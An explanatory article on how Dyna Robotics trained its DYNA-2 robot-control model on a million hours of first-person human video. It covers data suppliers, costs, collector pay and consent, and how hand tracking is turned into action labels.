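# How Dyna Robotics trained DYNA-2 on a million hours of first-person human video

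## What DYNA-2 is and why robots lack training data

DYNA-2 is a model for controlling robots that handle objects. Dyna Robotics, a company in Redwood City, California, announced it on 10 August 2026. The company trained it on more than one million hours of egocentric video, which is filmed by a camera worn by the person doing a task. The video shows roughly what that person sees, including their hands. The people on film cook, tidy, fold and assemble things, and no robot appears in the footage. Dyna Robotics (2026) put the total at about 170 years of waking life, which assumes a 16-hour day.

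Dyna says a robot can learn to handle objects from video of people doing it. Its main evidence is that models trained on more human video did better on robots, on average, at each step from 1,000 hours up to a million. Whether this kind of learning is possible is an old question in robotics, and there are good reasons for doubt. A human hand has five fingers and soft skin, while many working robot arms end in two hard prongs, and video doesn't show how firmly the person squeezed.

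Dyna's announcement called its result the first human-to-robot scaling law, meaning a fitted formula for how error or accuracy changes as training data grows. "First" is arguable, because six months earlier *EgoScale* (2026) had reported a regular relation between hours of human video and prediction error, and had found that the error tracked success on real robots. Dyna did use nearly fifty times as much data as *EgoScale*, which stopped at 20,854 hours. The rise in success from 20% to between 80% and 90%, which most news coverage repeated, applies to a single manufacturing task, as the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* pointed out. Dyna also described the training as "pure video", although it trained the model on estimates, made from the video, of how people's wrists moved and when their hands gripped. The training used no movement data recorded on a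 robot.

### Why robot data is scarce

People had written most of the text language models needed before anyone thought of training them. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of good, accessible text was around 300 trillion tokens. Text is also easy to train on, because a developer can take any passage, hide what comes next and check the model's guess against it.

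Robots have no such stock of training data. A training example for a robot usually pairs what the machine sensed with the movement it made next, and hardly anyone records that except to train robots. The usual way to get it is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images and joint positions. The model then learns to predict the recorded movements. A big advantage of this data is that it fits the robot exactly, because that robot produced it.

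This data is expensive because each hour of it takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. It often takes more, since Potter understands that only a fraction of what operators record is useful. Operators often cannot feel the object they are moving, so the recordings are weakest on delicate work, which is also the hardest for robots. To record a million hours in 250 working days, a company would need 500 robots, each with an operator for eight hours a day, even if every recording were usable. A rich company could afford this, but if all 500 robots were the same type, the recordings would suit that type best and become less useful if the company later changed the arm or gripper.

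Robot data also lacks variety. Robots mostly stay in laboratories and a few workplaces, while people wearing head-mounted cameras can record almost anywhere they go. Other researchers trained the model *DreamDojo* on 44,000 hours of egocentric video because they considered the range of objects and places in robot datasets too narrow.

Researchers gathered more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations and more than 53,000 hours of human video for JoyAI-RA 0.5, a robot model from the Chinese retailer JD, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Dyna's collection is about 19 times the size of JD's human video and 125 times the size of its robot data. Even so, Dyna co-founder Jason Ma said in an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, that robotics was somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that robots still had less data than language models did at the time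 of GPT-3.

"Action data is scarce, but video is everywhere," Ma said in the August announcement. Clear first-person footage of hands at work is much rarer than video in general, and Dyna had to get its million hours from data suppliers and its own recording.

### The basic terms, by way of a bottle cap

The model that controls a robot is called its policy. It takes in what the robot senses, mainly camera images and the positions of its joints, usually along with an instruction such as "open the bottle", and outputs the robot's next movements. Many policies predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk, such as gripping the bottle cap and giving it a quarter turn.

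An embodiment is a robot's or person's body, with its particular shape, joints, and hands or grippers. A person opens a bottle by twisting the cap with their fingertips, letting go and gripping again. A robot with a two-pronged gripper might have to rotate its whole wrist instead. The central difficulty in the DYNA-2 project is that a movement that works for one embodiment can be useless to another.

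Teaching the robot to open bottles by teleoperation alone would take a great many demonstrations, because the policy would be learning from scratch. Developers therefore split training into two stages. Pretraining, the first and much larger stage, is meant to give the model general skill. For DYNA-2, it used only human video. Post-training, the smaller second stage, adapts the pretrained model to one robot and one task using recordings from that robot.

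Dyna Robotics said that DYNA-2 could use a pair of five-fingered robot hands to twist open a bottle cap after post-training on 13 minutes of data, but the company didn't give a success rate. Dyna's technical report puts the amount of data at roughly ten minutes, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Either amount is tiny compared with the hours of demonstrations that robot developers usually collect.

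The two main families of policy differ in what they start from. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model pretrained on images and text, which developers then train to output robot actions. Such a model can find the cap in a picture and connect it with the word "cap". Images and text teach it much less about how a cap comes loose, so it has to learn that from robot recordings, which are scarce. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a survey of the field, calls this the grounding gap, meaning the difference between what a model has learned about language and what it can reliably do in the physical world. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe the same weakness in the best VLAs, which cope well with new words and objects but poorly with physical motions that were not in their training.

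DYNA-2 is a world-action model (WAM), a model that learns to predict both future video and future actions. WAMs usually start from a model that generates video. To continue a clip of fingers on a bottle cap, a video model has to predict that the cap will turn with the fingers while the bottle stays still. Supporters of WAMs hope that it is easier to get from that prediction to the right wrist movement than from the word "open". NVIDIA's survey presents this as a hypothesis, because clean matched comparisons were still missing when it was published.

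The same survey includes a small test of Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, which had no special training in robotics. The prompt was a single picture of a robot arm near a toaster and a request for a video in which the arm pushes down the lever and then picks up an orange. In the result, the arm moves smoothly to the lever and then to the orange, as requested. But the lever never goes all the way down, and the robot's pinching gripper turns into a hand with four fingers. Veo had evidently learned a lot about what handling objects looks like but rather little about this robot's abilities. This was one attempt with one prompt, so it proves nothing about WAMs in general, but it suggests that a model that has seen enough video still needs robot data to learn what a particular robot can do.

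### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model was not trained on the thing being tested. In accounts of DYNA-2, that thing may be a robot, a task or a customer's site, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

Dyna tested whether training on human hands alone prepares a model for a robot it has never seen. Before training the model on any robot data, Dyna compared the movements it predicted with those recorded in 39 tasks on two-armed robots. This tests only prediction, since the model doesn't have to control a robot.

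An unseen task is harder. For example, a robot that has practised other jobs would have to open a bottle without any bottle-opening examples. Ye and colleagues mean something close to this when they write about motions absent from training. Dyna did not claim that DYNA-2 can do unseen tasks. The company says a new task takes a few hours of data from the robot that will do it.

At an unseen site, the robot does a job it has already been post-trained for, but in a kitchen or laundry where nobody has recorded any data. The light, the table and the objects are different. Dyna Robotics used "zero-shot" in this sense when it reported a "zero-shot customer deployment" in which DYNA-2 passed quality checks far more often than its predecessor. This may well be the meaning that matters to a business buying robots, though it doesn't imply that the robot can do a new job on request.

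### From folding napkins to a million hours of video

Lindon Gao, York Yang and Jason Ma founded Dyna in 2024. Gao and Yang had built Caper AI, which made self-checkout shopping carts. The grocery delivery company Instacart bought Caper AI for $350 million in 2021. Ma had been a researcher at Google DeepMind and was lead author on Eureka, a paper about teaching robots dexterous skills.

Dyna's first plan looks almost like the opposite of DYNA-2. When the company came out of secrecy in March 2025, with $23.5 million from investors and a valuation of about $100 million, Gao wanted cheap pairs of stationary arms, with each pair mastering one job. Goldman (2025) reported in *Instacart bought his self-checkout startup for $350M* that Dyna meant to collect extensive data for specific tasks instead of costly data across a wide range of actions. General-purpose robots remained the long-term aim,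 but Gao thought they would take longer than the industry hoped.

DYNA-1, a VLA, followed in April 2025, and its main demonstration was folding napkins. In one 24-hour run it folded more than 850 of them to restaurant standard, or about one every hundred seconds, with a 99.4% success rate and at about 60% of human speed, according to Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*. Dyna then moved on to towels and clothes. By September 2025 its robots were running 16 hours a day in places such as hotels, restaurants and laundromats, the company told The Robot Report for *Dyna Robotics closes $120M funding round to scale robotics foundation model* (2025). Investors in the $120 million round included the investment arms of Nvidia and Amazon, and the round valued the company at more than $600 million. In early December 2026 Dyna was in talks to raise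 another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion.

Between those two models, Dyna switched from a VLA to a WAM, and from data carefully collected for single tasks to a million hours of video of people doing all sorts of things. Ma says Dyna did this because models built on images and text lack spatial reasoning and a sense of what happens when objects touch, and a model can learn both from video. He told TMTPost that customers don't know or care which kind of model is inside the robot, as long as it does the work.

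### What Dyna has and has not released

Dyna published a technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, on its own website. It released no weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), no code and no dataset. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reported this in mid-August 2026, and there is no sign that this has changed. In October, *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) still cited the work as a page on the company's site. Dyna rents out its robots for a monthly fee that covers hardware, upkeep and model updates, so customers get the model only inside a robot.

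Other developers have been more open. Anyone can download the weights of two other WAMs, Black Forest Labs' seven-billion-parameter *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and Runway's *Praxis-1*. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, published its robot model's weights and test scripts, so outsiders can check its scores. They can check much less of DYNA-2, but they could repeat part of the unseen-robot test on their own models, because 27 of the test's 39 tasks come from a public dataset.

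Dyna first collected the video and labelled it with estimates of how the hands moved. It then trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of video and measured the effect of each tenfold increase. It adapted the models to real robots using at most ten hours of recordings per task, and sent robots running DYNA-2 to work at customers' sites.

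## How the million hours of video were collected

Some of the video came from data partners and some from Dyna Robotics' own collection, but the company has revealed little else about who filmed it. It named no partner, camera or country in its announcement, and did not mention how many people took part, what they earned or what they had agreed to.

Dyna's researchers kept each source's share the same when they cut smaller training sets from the full million hours, so Dyna must know how much video came from each source. Those shares would be useful to know, because a robot would presumably learn different things from a million hours in home kitchens than from a million hours on sewing lines.

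One clue about the equipment comes from *OpenAI把AI推向物理世界，这家公司已造好引擎，下一站1000万小时人类经验* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It quotes Dyna's technical report, which describes the raw material as "sensorized recording" of people doing real tasks. This suggests that the headsets contained more than an ordinary camera, perhaps motion sensors, though there were several suppliers and the headsets may have varied. Dyna also wrote that the supply of such recordings has almost no upper limit. That may be true of what people could record, but collecting the recordings depends on getting headsets to them.

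### Maxinsights, the reported main supplier

Chinese media have identified one of the partners as Maxinsights, a data company that started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. In September 2026, *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人*, an article on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), called it the largest supplier of DYNA-2's million hours. Six days later 机器之心 called it Dyna's largest data partner.

The second article does little to confirm the first, because both read like advertisements for Maxinsights and share so many figures that they probably rely on the same company material. South Park Commons' *Maxinsights*, an investor's profile of the company, lists Yuguang Yuan and Kun Wang as founders and doesn't mention Dyna. In November, Yuan said in a podcast interview, 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* (2026), that customers had got better models by using at least a million hours of data. The same podcast had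 interviewed Dyna's Jason Ma in October. This fits Dyna, but Yuan didn't name a customer in the interview.

The claim that Maxinsights was the largest supplier is at least plausible given how much footage it had. In 2025, a leading American AI company placed Maxinsights' first order for egocentric video, for 200 hours. The total reached about 20,000 hours by the end of that year and 200,000 early in 2026. By September, Maxinsights reported a stock of 1.5 million. If it supplied half of Dyna's million hours, people must have filmed at least 300,000 of those hours between early 2026 and the launch in August. But the largest supplier could have provided as little as a fifth if Dyna had enough partners.

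凤凰网 reported that there were more than 5,000 collectors. Many are homemakers, and others cook in restaurants, work in workshops, pick fruit, repair cars or look after old people. Together they can record up to 450,000 hours a month, or about 90 hours each. Two months later, 钛媒体 reported 4,000 collectors, which would raise the average to about 112 hours for the same total. Over 22 working days, these averages come to four or five hours of recording a day. That is plausible for people who do it as a job, and Yuan said that Maxinsights relies on fairly professional collectors whom it manages directly, unlike companies that get people to film for a bit of extra income.

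Fewer than ten full-time employees run the collection operation, so software and local teams must do most of the managing. According to 凤凰网, a software agent tracks what the footage covers. If there are plenty of restaurant kitchens and too few repair shops, it sends headsets and people to repair shops. It also checks for stretches where nothing useful happens, staged scenes and headsets that have slipped. Collectors change scenes every two weeks to keep the footage varied. The company counts more than 50,000 scenes, which would average about 30 hours each, although nobody has explained what counts as a scene.

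The share of raw footage that is usable is hard to establish. 机器之心 reported a 98% yield, meaning the share of recorded hours that end up as usable training data. 凤凰网 instead gave 98% as the share of quality checking that software handles, with people reviewing only the cases the software is unsure about. When the podcast's host asked Yuan what share of footage the company rejects, Yuan said the number was hard to judge because rejected video often goes back through processing. 凤凰网 also gave an example with four stages of processing, in which 95% of the video passes each stage and only 81% is left at the end. By the same arithmetic, a 98% yield would require about 99.5% to pass each stage, which would be remarkably high for video recorded by head-mounted cameras while people work.

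Maxinsights also sells to Dyna's competitors. The two September articles list Google DeepMind and the robot makers Figure and 1X as customers, and Genesis AI, another robot developer, gets its first-person video only from Maxinsights. By then the company had delivered more than two million hours, half a million more than it had in stock, so it has probably sold some of the same hours to more than one buyer. A rival with enough money could buy something similar to whatever Dyna bought from such a supplier. 凤凰网 pointed out that at full capacity Maxinsights could film another million hours in a little over two months. At that rate, and with no other customers, it would take 20 months to film the nine million hours Dyna still needs to reach its next target of ten million.

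### What the collectors wear

Maxinsights started with head-mounted GoPro cameras, but people's hands kept leaving the picture because they don't always look at them. It then built a headset with six cameras that together cover 270 degrees. Four mostly film the hands and parts of the body, and there is one on each side. The latest version has four cameras, is lighter and sits on the head like a cap. Yuan told the podcast that four are enough to keep the hands in view and that dropping two saves money.

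A phone is cheaper still. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in February 2026 researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group proposed hanging an ordinary smartphone from a neck mount and using software to sort and label the video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions a better option than a phone, Ego-OSCAR, which is an open headset design with stereo cameras and motion sensors. Its parts cost less than $200, and its designers have released the software and about 550 hours of annotated video.

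Some developers have people wear or hold more equipment. Tesla had data collectors for its Optimus robot fold shirts while wearing a helmet and a backpack, with five cameras pointed at their hands. Genesis AI combined first-person video with recordings from sensor gloves. In an approach called UMI, people do the job holding a gripper shaped like the robot's, so the robot can copy the gripper's movements almost directly. Xiaomi pretrained its robot model on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. Unlike the people DYNA-2 learned from, who used their own hands, people using UMI need to be given a gripper before they can start, and they can't do everything with it that they can do with their fingers.

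People in the industry disagree about how good the recording equipment has to be. Yao Maoqing, who runs Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told 张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*, that phones and action cameras had been enough for early customers but that buyers now expect much more. Yao has a commercial interest in saying so, since Mifeng had just produced its 20,000th capture kit. But Zhu Xing, a buyer who heads Ant Group's robotics company, made a similar point in 彭 (2026), *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”*. He said that video of bare hands from a headband loses much of its value for training delicate movements if the reconstructed hand positions are too inaccurate.

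Figure's results suggest the opposite. Members of the public film chores for its Index project and need only a phone. 红星新闻's *让普通人给机器人喂数据* (2026) reported Figure's finding that pretraining on this video raised its robots' success rate from 9% to 56% in 30 homes where nobody had collected any data. Both sides could be right, because rough video may teach a model how a kitchen works without showing exactly where a fingertip goes. DYNA-2's training depends on estimates of wrist movement, so accuracy probably mattered to Dyna, but how much it needed is unclear.

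### Ordinary work or paid tasks

The cheapest way to film someone working is to film people who would be doing the work anyway. At a Chinese garment factory that 易 described, management gave the sewing workers headbands with a small camera on the front and paid them an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear them. Soon nearly everyone in the factory wore one. The data buyer gets footage of skilled workers handling real fabric, and the factory still gets its clothes. But sewing workers spread, fold and stitch cloth all day, so the footage is repetitive.

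Homes offer more variety, and collectors there often film set tasks for pay. In September 2026, Mifeng opened a platform for this, where anyone can rent a headset and pick a task. By August, when Figure renamed its app Index, it had paid $15 million for 16 million videos, or a little under a dollar each. By October, people had uploaded 37.5 million. In the United States, Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, also pays gig workers to film. The company told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*) that its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

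Assigning tasks lets a company request footage it lacks, such as footage of a blocked sink or an unusual kind of packaging. But people paid by the hour may perform for the camera, for example by wiping a clean table or wiping the same one repeatedly. Mifeng cuts deliberate repetition before paying, and Maxinsights uses software to look for staged clips. Natural mistakes are worth keeping because a robot will also drop things and needs examples of what people do next.

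The retailer JD has the most ambitious plan for the crowd approach. In April 2026 it announced that it would gather ten million hours within two years from as many as 600,000 people. That is about 17 hours per person over two years, whereas a Maxinsights collector records five times as much in a month. JD's approach should cover far more homes and habits, but footage from 600,000 beginners will also need more checking than footage from 5,000 regulars. Nobody has published a comparison of what robots learn from the two approaches. Dyna hasn't said whether its own footage came from many people filming a little or from fewer people filming a lot.

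### What an hour of video costs

In China, data from portable equipment sells for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and teleoperation data for about 500 to 1,000 yuan, according to 易. The teleoperation price reflects how little usable data a robot produces. He He, a vice-president at JD's technology arm, said that a year earlier an operator could run a robot for eight hours and get one hour of usable data.

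At these prices, a million hours of human video would cost 100 million to 300 million yuan, or roughly $14 million to $43 million. So the video may have cost between a tenth and a third of the about $143 million Dyna had raised in its two announced funding rounds by the time it trained DYNA-2. A million hours of teleoperation would have cost between half and all of that money. These estimates are rough because Dyna hasn't published what it paid, it collected some of the video itself, and American prices may differ.

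Maxinsights' revenue provides a rough check. Yuan expects annual recurring revenue of around $250 million in 2026, up from about $1 million the year before. If the company worked at full capacity all year and sold every hour once, it would earn about $46 an hour, slightly above the top of the Chinese range. But it doesn't always work at full capacity, which makes this estimate too low, and it probably sells some hours more than once, which would make the estimate too high as a price per sale.

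Part of the gap between the 10 yuan a worker gets and the 100 to 300 a buyer pays goes to buying headsets, finding the factory, and moving, storing, labeling and checking the video. There may also be several layers of subcontractors between the buyer and the factory. 易 also points out that the hours people record, the hours a platform accepts and the hours a customer finally accepts are three different totals. Dyna's million hours are what went into training, so the cameras probably ran for a good deal longer.

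Few suppliers can work at this scale. According to Yao, large customers now expect 50,000 to 100,000 hours a week, while a new company might struggle to deliver 1,000 in a month. A single customer ordering 100,000 hours a week would take nearly all of Maxinsights' output. Mifeng expects to need equipment and other fixed assets worth several hundred million yuan to collect ten million hours.

### Variety and volume

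More video helps only if it shows something new. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one video a hundred thousand times might add up to 100,000 hours but would add hardly any information. No supplier would do that, but footage of a factory full of people making the same shirt comes fairly close to that kind of repetition.

Robot developers already complain that the training data is lopsided. Yao thinks there is far too much video of people folding clothes and would like more of plumbing and car repair. Zhu told 彭 that some robot models had three or five times as much training data as others but still did worse on certain tasks because the data was so unbalanced. Since early 2025, Zhu's company has largely stopped buying ready-made footage and instead orders the footage its models lack. It tries the harder kinds of filming itself before handing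 them to suppliers, and takes delivery continuously so it can correct problems early.

Maxinsights makes much the same argument about its own stock of video. The ten-millionth hour will resemble the existing footage much more than the ten-thousandth did, so collectors have to look for what is missing. Maxinsights sells planned collection and so has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning applies to any collector, including Dyna, which plans to reach ten million hours. If most of the new hours came from the same homes and workshops, that tenfold increase would be a weaker test than the step from 100,000 hours to a million, provided the earlier step added many new places. Without figures on people and places, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement between Dyna's training sets came from more hours and how much from more variety.

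### Footage that others can use

Outsiders who want to try this can now get large amounts of similar video. In September 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) described a 100,000-hour collection that the data company Lightwheel had recently put online. It covers cleaning, tidying, assembly, construction and shop work. In November, NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours under the name Human-1M, with continuous head and hand tracking and written descriptions of what people are doing.

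The "1M" refers to a million-hour collection inside NVIDIA, which has released a tenth of it. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, expects the public tenth to be enough for universities and small teams to train serious models, and thinks it will test transfer between bodies better than more simulated data would. NVIDIA itself trained its robot model GR00T 2, also from November, on over 400,000 hours of first-person video alongside robot recordings. Average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% with none of the human video to 70% with all of it.

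A laboratory could use either public collection to repeat Dyna's comparison at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours, but even the two combined are too small to repeat it at a million. The mix of homes, workplaces and cameras would also differ from Dyna's. That could make the test more useful, since a similar result would suggest that Dyna's finding doesn't depend on its particular suppliers.

### Pay, consent and privacy

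None of the reporting on working conditions in this trade is about people who filmed for Dyna. Most of it comes from China, where journalists have tried the work themselves.

When Mifeng presented its platform in August 2026, staff said it would pay 45 yuan an hour. 易 signed up in October and found a basic rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, with a bonus of up to 25 yuan an hour for people who record enough in a day. Half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores produced just over 20 minutes of accepted video and earned less than 10 yuan. Collectors also have to rent the headset, normally for about 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate they would need nearly two accepted hours a day to cover the rent. During a promotion the rent was 19 yuan a day, with a minimum rental of a week. Another journalist lost ten yuan in a day of part-time collecting for Mifeng, according to the title of 电厂's *在“觅蜂派”兼职做数据采集，我一天倒亏十元*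 (2026).

Yao says the platform removes only useless footage, such as rest breaks and moments when the hands are out of view, and that more than 95% of what remains goes into training. This may be fair to the buyer, but collectors still bear the loss for every rejected minute. In a month of trials, the platform signed up 20,000 users, who submitted about 13,000 tasks. That is fewer than one each, so many of them evidently registered without filming anything.

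The garment workers don't have to rent anything, and they are paid for hours they would have worked anyway. One of them, whom 易 calls Zhang Li, found the headband tiring after a while but was glad of the money and didn't think much about it. The workers knew they were getting a bonus but not where the video would go or what it was for, and many didn't mind. It is hard to call this informed consent, and it can't be easy to refuse when the boss is the one handing out the cameras. People at labour agencies also told 易 about an idea to have workers in unnamed "confidential institutions" wear cameras, but 易 could not confirm that anyone had carried it out.

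A headset worn in a kitchen can also record people who never agreed to be filmed, such as children and visitors, along with the post on the table. Mifeng told 红星新闻 that it detects sensitive content, hides faces and personal details, checks users' identities, has them sign electronic contracts and keeps records of their permission. The outlet doubted whether these measures would cover everything that can happen in so many private places. A contract with the wearer doesn't give a flatmate's permission, so the flatmate has to rely on the software detecting them.

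A robot that learned to sew from such footage might compete with Zhang for work, and 易 ends with the thought that people are training the workers of the future. Such a robot is not close. Zhang can feel through her fingertips whether the cloth has slipped and adjusts her grip at once, and the camera on her forehead doesn't record any of that. For now, she earns 10 yuan for each hour of video, and a data company can keep selling that hour after she is no longer paid for it.

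## Turning video of hands into training data

Teleoperation records the robot's joint angles and the operator's command with each camera image, but a video of a person opening a bottle includes neither. O'Shei points out that it also lacks information about joint torques (the turning forces at each joint), touch and the motor limits of any particular robot.

The missing commands matter because a command often differs from the movement that follows. To hold a bottle tightly, an operator may tell the gripper to close all the way. The bottle stops the prongs early, but the motor keeps pushing them against it, which creates the tight grip. A video of a person shows only where the fingers stopped, so a loose grip and a tight one can look the same.

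Dyna filled part of this gap with pseudo-action labels. It estimated wrist movement and grip from the video, then used those estimates as if they were recorded robot actions. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna's labelling also included 3D hand tracking. Dyna has revealed less about the other steps, but other developers and its reported supplier, Maxinsights, have described how they do them.

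### From a bottle cap to a label

The usual first step in processing headset video is to work out how the camera moved, since it sits on a moving head. Software follows fixed points in the room, such as the corner of a table, and calculates the camera movement that would explain how they shifted in the picture. According to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, republished on the portal Sina (新浪网), Maxinsights uses SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map of the surroundings while finding the camera's place in it. Dyna must have done something similar or bought footage that a supplier had already processed, because wrist movements are hard to interpret without it.

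Dyna does report the next step, hand tracking. A model trained on images of hands estimates the 3D positions of the wrist and finger joints, including any that are out of sight. A common layout has 21 points, four for each finger and one for the wrist, and *OpenEgo* (2025) used it to combine hand data from six collections. The tracker also has to tell the two hands apart, because one holds the bottle while the other turns the cap.

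Dyna's labels record much less than 21 points, only the wrist's pose (its position and the direction it faces) and whether the hand is gripping. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of label, with a single number for how closed the hand is. A simple way to get that number is to measure the gap between the thumb and the fingertips. This format suits robots because a two-pronged gripper also has a position, a direction and an opening.

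The label leaves out a lot of what people do with bottle caps. If someone turns their whole hand, the label shows a closed hand and a rotating wrist, which a robot could copy. If they roll the cap between thumb and forefinger, the label shows only a closed hand that hardly moves. The video still shows the cap turning, and DYNA-2 also learns to predict video. But Dyna presumably had to use the robot recordings from post-training to teach the model how to move the fingers of its five-fingered robot hands.

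Each clip also needs a text description. Maxinsights writes these in layers of increasing detail. In 新智元's example, the layers are a hotel room, cleaning the room, setting out a kettle, and putting the kettle on the table with both hands. A person or software also has to mark the frames where each action starts and ends. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a fully automatic system that splits hand video of any length into short clips and labels them with movements and instructions. Some errors are acceptable, according to the paper, because pretraining only has to teach common knowledge and patterns of movement. DYNA-2 follows written instructions, so at least some of Dyna's clips probably had text too.

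### How a moving wrist becomes an action

Labels for hand movement have to account for the camera's movement, or they can send a robot in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a person leans 5 cm to the right between two frames a fifth of a second apart, and the camera moves with them. The wrist is 10 cm to the right of the camera in the first frame and 7 cm to the right in the second. Measured from the camera's starting position, the wrist went from 10 cm to 5 + 7 = 12 cm, so it moved 2 cm to the right. A label that ignored the camera's movement would record 3 cm to the left.

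Turning the head also causes large errors. A two-degree turn makes a hand half a metre away seem to shift by nearly 2 cm, as far as the wrist really moved in this example.

Suppose the wrist also rotated by 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians, around the bottle's upright axis. *ThinkWorld* (2026) describes a wrist movement with six numbers, three for distance in metres and three for rotation in radians. If the first axis points right and the third points up, this movement is (0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.26). Adding a 1 for a closed hand gives a label roughly like those Dyna uses, and a short sequence of these labels makes an action chunk.

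This is a relative action, which means that it gives the movement from the wrist's current pose instead of a destination in the room. Twisting a cap on a table and twisting one on a high shelf can then have the same label. In general, let $C_t$ be the camera's pose in the room at time $t$, and $H_t$ the wrist's pose as seen from the camera. The wrist's pose in the room is $W_t = C_t H_t$, and the relative action, measured along the wrist's own axes, is

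$$A_t = W_t^{-1} W_{t+1} = H_t^{-1}\,(C_t^{-1} C_{t+1})\,H_{t+1}.$$

The part in brackets is the camera's movement between the two frames, which drops out of the formula only if the head stays perfectly still. Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements* correctly explains that relative wrist movements remove the dependence on the camera's absolute position, but the formula still requires the camera's movement.

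Developers choose different axes and formats. *ThinkWorld* measures people's wrist poses in a frame centred on the person, with one axis pointing up and another pointing the way the person faces. *Innata-0* (2026) uses small steps from the wrist's current pose, as in the formula, but represents each step with nine numbers because it uses six to describe the rotation.

### How labels go wrong

Labelling tends to fail during the movements of interest, such as gripping. When someone grips a bottle cap, the cap and the palm hide the fingertips, so the tracker has to estimate their positions from what hands usually look like. The resulting grasp signal may flicker between open and closed, or the data may show a hand letting go of a bottle that stays in the air.

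Fast movement blurs the picture, so the wrist's estimated position jitters or the tracker loses the hand for a few frames. If software fills in the missing positions along a straight line, the label shows a smooth, steady movement where the person made a quick flick.

When hands cross, the tracker can mix up left and right, and each wrist then seems to jump to the other's position. If the wrists are 30 cm apart and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the labels imply a speed of nine metres a second. That is far too fast for someone opening a bottle, so the error is easy to spot. A mix-up that lasts for the whole clip is harder to find, because every movement looks normal even though the hand holding the bottle has the label of the hand twisting the cap.

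Drift comes from small errors in the camera's estimated position that add up as the person walks around. 新智元 describes a demonstration in which someone leaves a room, walks a loop and returns, and the path calculated by Maxinsights' software also ends close to where it began. Slow drift does little harm to relative actions, because an error that grows to 10 cm over ten minutes adds less than 0.2 mm each second. A sudden correction is more harmful. If the software recognises the starting point and corrects the whole 10 cm at once, both hands seem to jerk in the same direction even though the person did nothing unusual.

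The main error on difficult footage fell by more than half between versions 0.5 and 1.0 of Maxinsights' tracking model, 新智元 reported. This was an internal test, and the drop doesn't show how good the new version is without the starting error. People correct some of the labels, and the company uses the corrections to train the next version.

With a million hours of video, random errors matter less because they partly cancel out, but consistent errors remain. If a tracker always labels hidden fingers as open, the model will learn to twist caps with an open hand. Testing the model on more human video wouldn't reveal this, because the test labels would contain the same mistake. Dyna's tests on recorded robot movements are more convincing here because a robot's own sensors measured those movements.

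### Which clips to keep

Developers throw out clips with bad labels or with nothing worth learning. The only account of how Dyna did this is 中财网's *Dyna-2验证百万小时定律 具身智能机器人加速落地* (2026), which cites an analysts' note that credits the company with a thorough process for cleaning and checking data, but gives no details.

Filtering can remove nearly all of the video if nobody recorded it as training data for robots. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru et al., 2026) started with 2,000 ten-second clips from 100DOH, a collection already selected for hands touching objects. Only 187 clips showed a person handling something in a meaningful way. Of those, the researchers dropped 41 because the hand or object left the picture, 29 because nothing happened or the action ran across a cut, and 34 because of camera movement, a failed 3D reconstruction or some other problem. That left 83 clips, or 4% of the original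 2,000.

At that rate, a company would need 24 million hours of video to get one million usable ones. Headset footage should have a much higher yield, since collectors know to keep their hands in view and there are no cuts. The 98% yield that 机器之心 reported for Maxinsights is hard to compare with this 4%, because the two figures may reflect very different standards for a usable clip. Paliwal and colleagues needed a full 3D reconstruction of the object as well as the hand, which Dyna's labels don't require.

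Strict filtering also skews the data, because dropping every clip with hidden fingers leaves too few firm grips and too many hands hovering in plain view. A world-action model can avoid this problem because it can still learn to predict video from clips with unreliable movement labels. *Ego4WAM* (2026) tried this with 12,000 hours of video with valid labels and about 3,000 hours of video-only footage.

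### What "pure video" means

Dyna Robotics announced that it trained DYNA-2 on "pure video instead of scarce action data". In the same announcement, it describes training the model to predict both the next frame and the next action. A model can't learn to predict actions without examples of them, so these claims are compatible only if "action data" means movements recorded on robots, which Dyna left out of pretraining.

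Other researchers also use "pure" loosely. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) discusses DYNA-2 under the heading of pure egocentric pretraining, alongside *EgoScale*, whose data it describes as action-labelled. Here "pure" means that the data comes only from people. Even "video" may not fully describe DYNA-2's data, since the headsets may have had motion sensors.

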